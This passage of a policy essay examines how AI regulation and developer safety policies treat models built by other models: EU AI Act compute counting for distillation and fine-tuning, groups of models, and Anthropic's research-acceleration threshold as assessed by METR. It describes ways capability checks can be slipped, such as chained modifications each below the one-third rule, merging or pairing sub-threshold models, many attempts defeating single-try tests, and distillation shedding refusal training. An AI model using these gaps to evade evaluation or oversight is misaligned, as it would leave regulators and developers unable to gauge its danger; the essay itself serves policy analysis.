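Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, because it is known early and hard to dispute, but it is a poor way to decide which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act partly reflects this by requiring evaluations of models above its compute threshold.

### Limits on a maker and on its creations

A limit on a maker doesn't limit its creations unless someone tests them too. Suppose a law forbids models above 100 on some scale, and a model at level x can build models up to level 0.9x + 20. A permitted model at 90 can then build a forbidden one at 101. Testing the first model would reveal this only if the testers checked what it could build.

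Safeguards don't pass automatically from maker to creation either. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about weapons, but another model that learns chemistry from its answers won't necessarily learn to refuse. Developers therefore try to control what others make from their models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5.5 stops some outside developers from editing the model's earlier context, which Anthropic says makes large-scale distillation harder. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a safeguard that passes requests for help with developing frontier language models to an Opus model.

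These measures make it harder to create a dangerous model, but they don't show whether a particular creation is dangerous. Finding that out depends on whether the creation triggers the law at all.

### How the EU counts derived models

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Its guidelines then distinguish several cases.

| Compute | Does it count towards the new model's total? |
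|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Experiments that help only through lessons learnt by humans | No |

So if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, but not the compute used to train the model that generated them.

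Suppose a teacher has 500 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴. The teacher generated one trillion of those tokens privately. Generating a token takes the teacher about a third as many operations as training on one, so generating them adds 10²⁴ operations. The student's total is 2.8 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU's threshold, although the teacher's training took about five times the threshold.

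A student model distilled from a dangerous teacher may still be dangerous. If the danger threshold in biology is a score of 60, the teacher scores 90, and distillation lowers the score by 20 points, the student scores 70 and is still above the threshold. Distillation often preserves reasoning better than factual knowledge, so the student may retain dangerous skills well when they depend mainly on reasoning.

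It is less clear how the rules apply when a company distills its own model. The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after its large first training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart. A student model distilled by the same company might therefore keep its teacher's classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that distilled versions inherit the original's compute.

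That reading fits poorly with the rule in the table, which applies even if the teacher and the student count as the same model. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the matter. If a different company trains the student, the argument about a shared life doesn't apply, and the student would fall outside the presumption of systemic risk unless the Commission designated it.

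A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only "in exceptional circumstances". If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too.

A chain of companies could stay below this limit. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute spent on it so far. Total compute grows by a factor of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, but no single modification reaches a third. The Commission describes the one-third rule as an indication, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But someone would have to notice the change, and five small changes are easier to miss than one large one.

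California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set an absolute limit instead. It would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it applies to developers. A company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations remains a "frontier developer" when it makes smaller ones, but another company doesn't become one by distilling that large model.

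The exemption for lessons learnt by humans may matter most in a longer chain of creation. When people experiment with training methods, the compute they use doesn't count towards the next model's total. If an AI system ran the experiments and applied the lessons itself, the exemption as the Commission words it wouldn't apply, and the general rule suggests that the compute should count. A large research effort by AI systems could then push a small model over the threshold. It would be difficult to work out how much of that research contributed to each model.

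### Groups of models

A group can also reach a level that none of its members reaches. Suppose an attack requires a score of 80 in both finding software weaknesses and exploiting them. One model scores 90 at finding them and 40 at exploiting them, and another scores the reverse. Neither could carry out the attack alone, but together they could if the first passed the weaknesses it found to the second to exploit.

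Copies of a single model can do the same if success is easy to recognize and the copies don't all fail for the same reason. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts, but a test that gives it one attempt would rate it as nearly harmless.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, argues that the AI Act assumes a simpler supply chain than the real one, in which models build on each other's outputs and a single product may combine several of them. For example, suppose four models each took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU's compute threshold. If a developer merges their weights into one model, the operations are added together, and the total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold. The four models stay below it if they work side by side, because each counts as a separate model.

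Testing the group as a whole would solve this for a fixed product. Testing is harder when anyone can combine the models, because 20 models can form more than a million groups (2ⁿ − 1 for *n* models), even before counting copies.

### The test of a twofold acceleration

A threshold based on the pace of research covers groups automatically, since it measures what a company's people and models achieve together. Anthropic's policy has a two-part threshold for automated AI research. The first part is whether a model could substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers. The second is whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, and for this Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. One unusually good model isn't enough to meet the second part, and neither is faster progress from buying more computers.

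In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show such a doubling and that the model was far from substituting for its researchers. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release, using five kinds of task over ten working days of access. It considered whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic regarded the results as consistent with its own finding. But METR wasn't checking compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

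Estimates soon moved closer to the threshold. A later system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, reported that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate was higher than the card's because it included newer, unreleased models.

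METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, short of a doubling. The same calculation with the top of the interval, 2.8, gives 2.4, so the threshold of a doubling lies within the range of uncertainty.

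Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its own policy.

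Outsiders can't easily check these judgements, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended this, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR acknowledged that the index could exaggerate the acceleration because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

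### What could reveal a creation threshold in advance

Anthropic's test can be seen as an attempt to detect a creation threshold before a model crosses it. Faster research is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold. In the earlier example with a threshold of 100, a system at 95 might double the speed of human researchers and still be unable to build its own equal. A system at 105 could start an endless rise, but its first creation would be only half a point better, which hardly anyone would notice if people with AI assistants were already gaining 5 points per generation.

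The substitution test comes closer to measuring the right thing, but it can also give a late warning. As Chalmers noted, people may be far above the creation threshold. If so, a model could be much worse than Anthropic's researchers and still build something slightly better than itself.

Letting models build successors alone would give more direct evidence. Suppose that models at 80 and 90 build successors at 78 and 89. The shortfall drops from 2 points to 1, and a straight line through these results reaches zero at 100, which is the estimated threshold. But if the second successor is really at 89.5, the line puts the threshold at about 93. An error of half a point would then mean that the threshold is about 3 points above the stronger model instead of 10. Waiting until a model builds a successor better than itself would settle the question, but that successor would already exist.

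Measuring the pace of progress also takes time. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, its pace doubles, and a model's score is uncertain by four points. The extra progress is no larger than the uncertainty after four months, but after a year it is 12 points, which is easy to detect. METR published its estimate 13 months after the start of the faster period it identified. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If each model contributes to the next, evidence about the pace could arrive several generations late.

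Evaluations that accompany a public release are similarly delayed, because nobody outside the company may have seen the models that do the research. Regular tests of unreleased models would shorten the delay. To leave time to act on the results, these tests would have to start well before the pace doubles, perhaps when it reaches 1.3 or 1.5 times the old pace.

### What the formal results can contribute

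Alexander's theorem suggests a rule that would limit what AI systems create without requiring tests of each creation. If AI systems could build only minds they totally endorsed, every chain of creation would end. But a creation with lower ordinal intelligence than its maker could still be far better at breaking into computers, and nobody could apply the rule to today's neural networks.

The formal results establish that a weak maker can create something strong, as with the program that prints every program and the agent that adds an axiom it can't prove. Neither example shows that a model below some legal threshold could build a dangerous one with a realistic amount of computing, which only empirical evidence can show. Similarly, the 95% chance of success for groups follows from the assumptions, but whether copies of a real model fail independently has to be tested by experiment.

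Only empirical evidence, not proof, supports the risk from distilled models and the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace. The experiments on chess programs and small language models didn't test for dangerous abilities, and the evidence on pace comes from a single company. No theorem establishes where a creation threshold lies for real AI systems, or that there is only one.

Suppose a maker is below a danger level and dominates its creation on every ability relevant to that danger. If greater ability never makes a model less dangerous, the creation is below the level too. This inference needs no experiment, but we still have to test the creation to establish that its maker dominates it.
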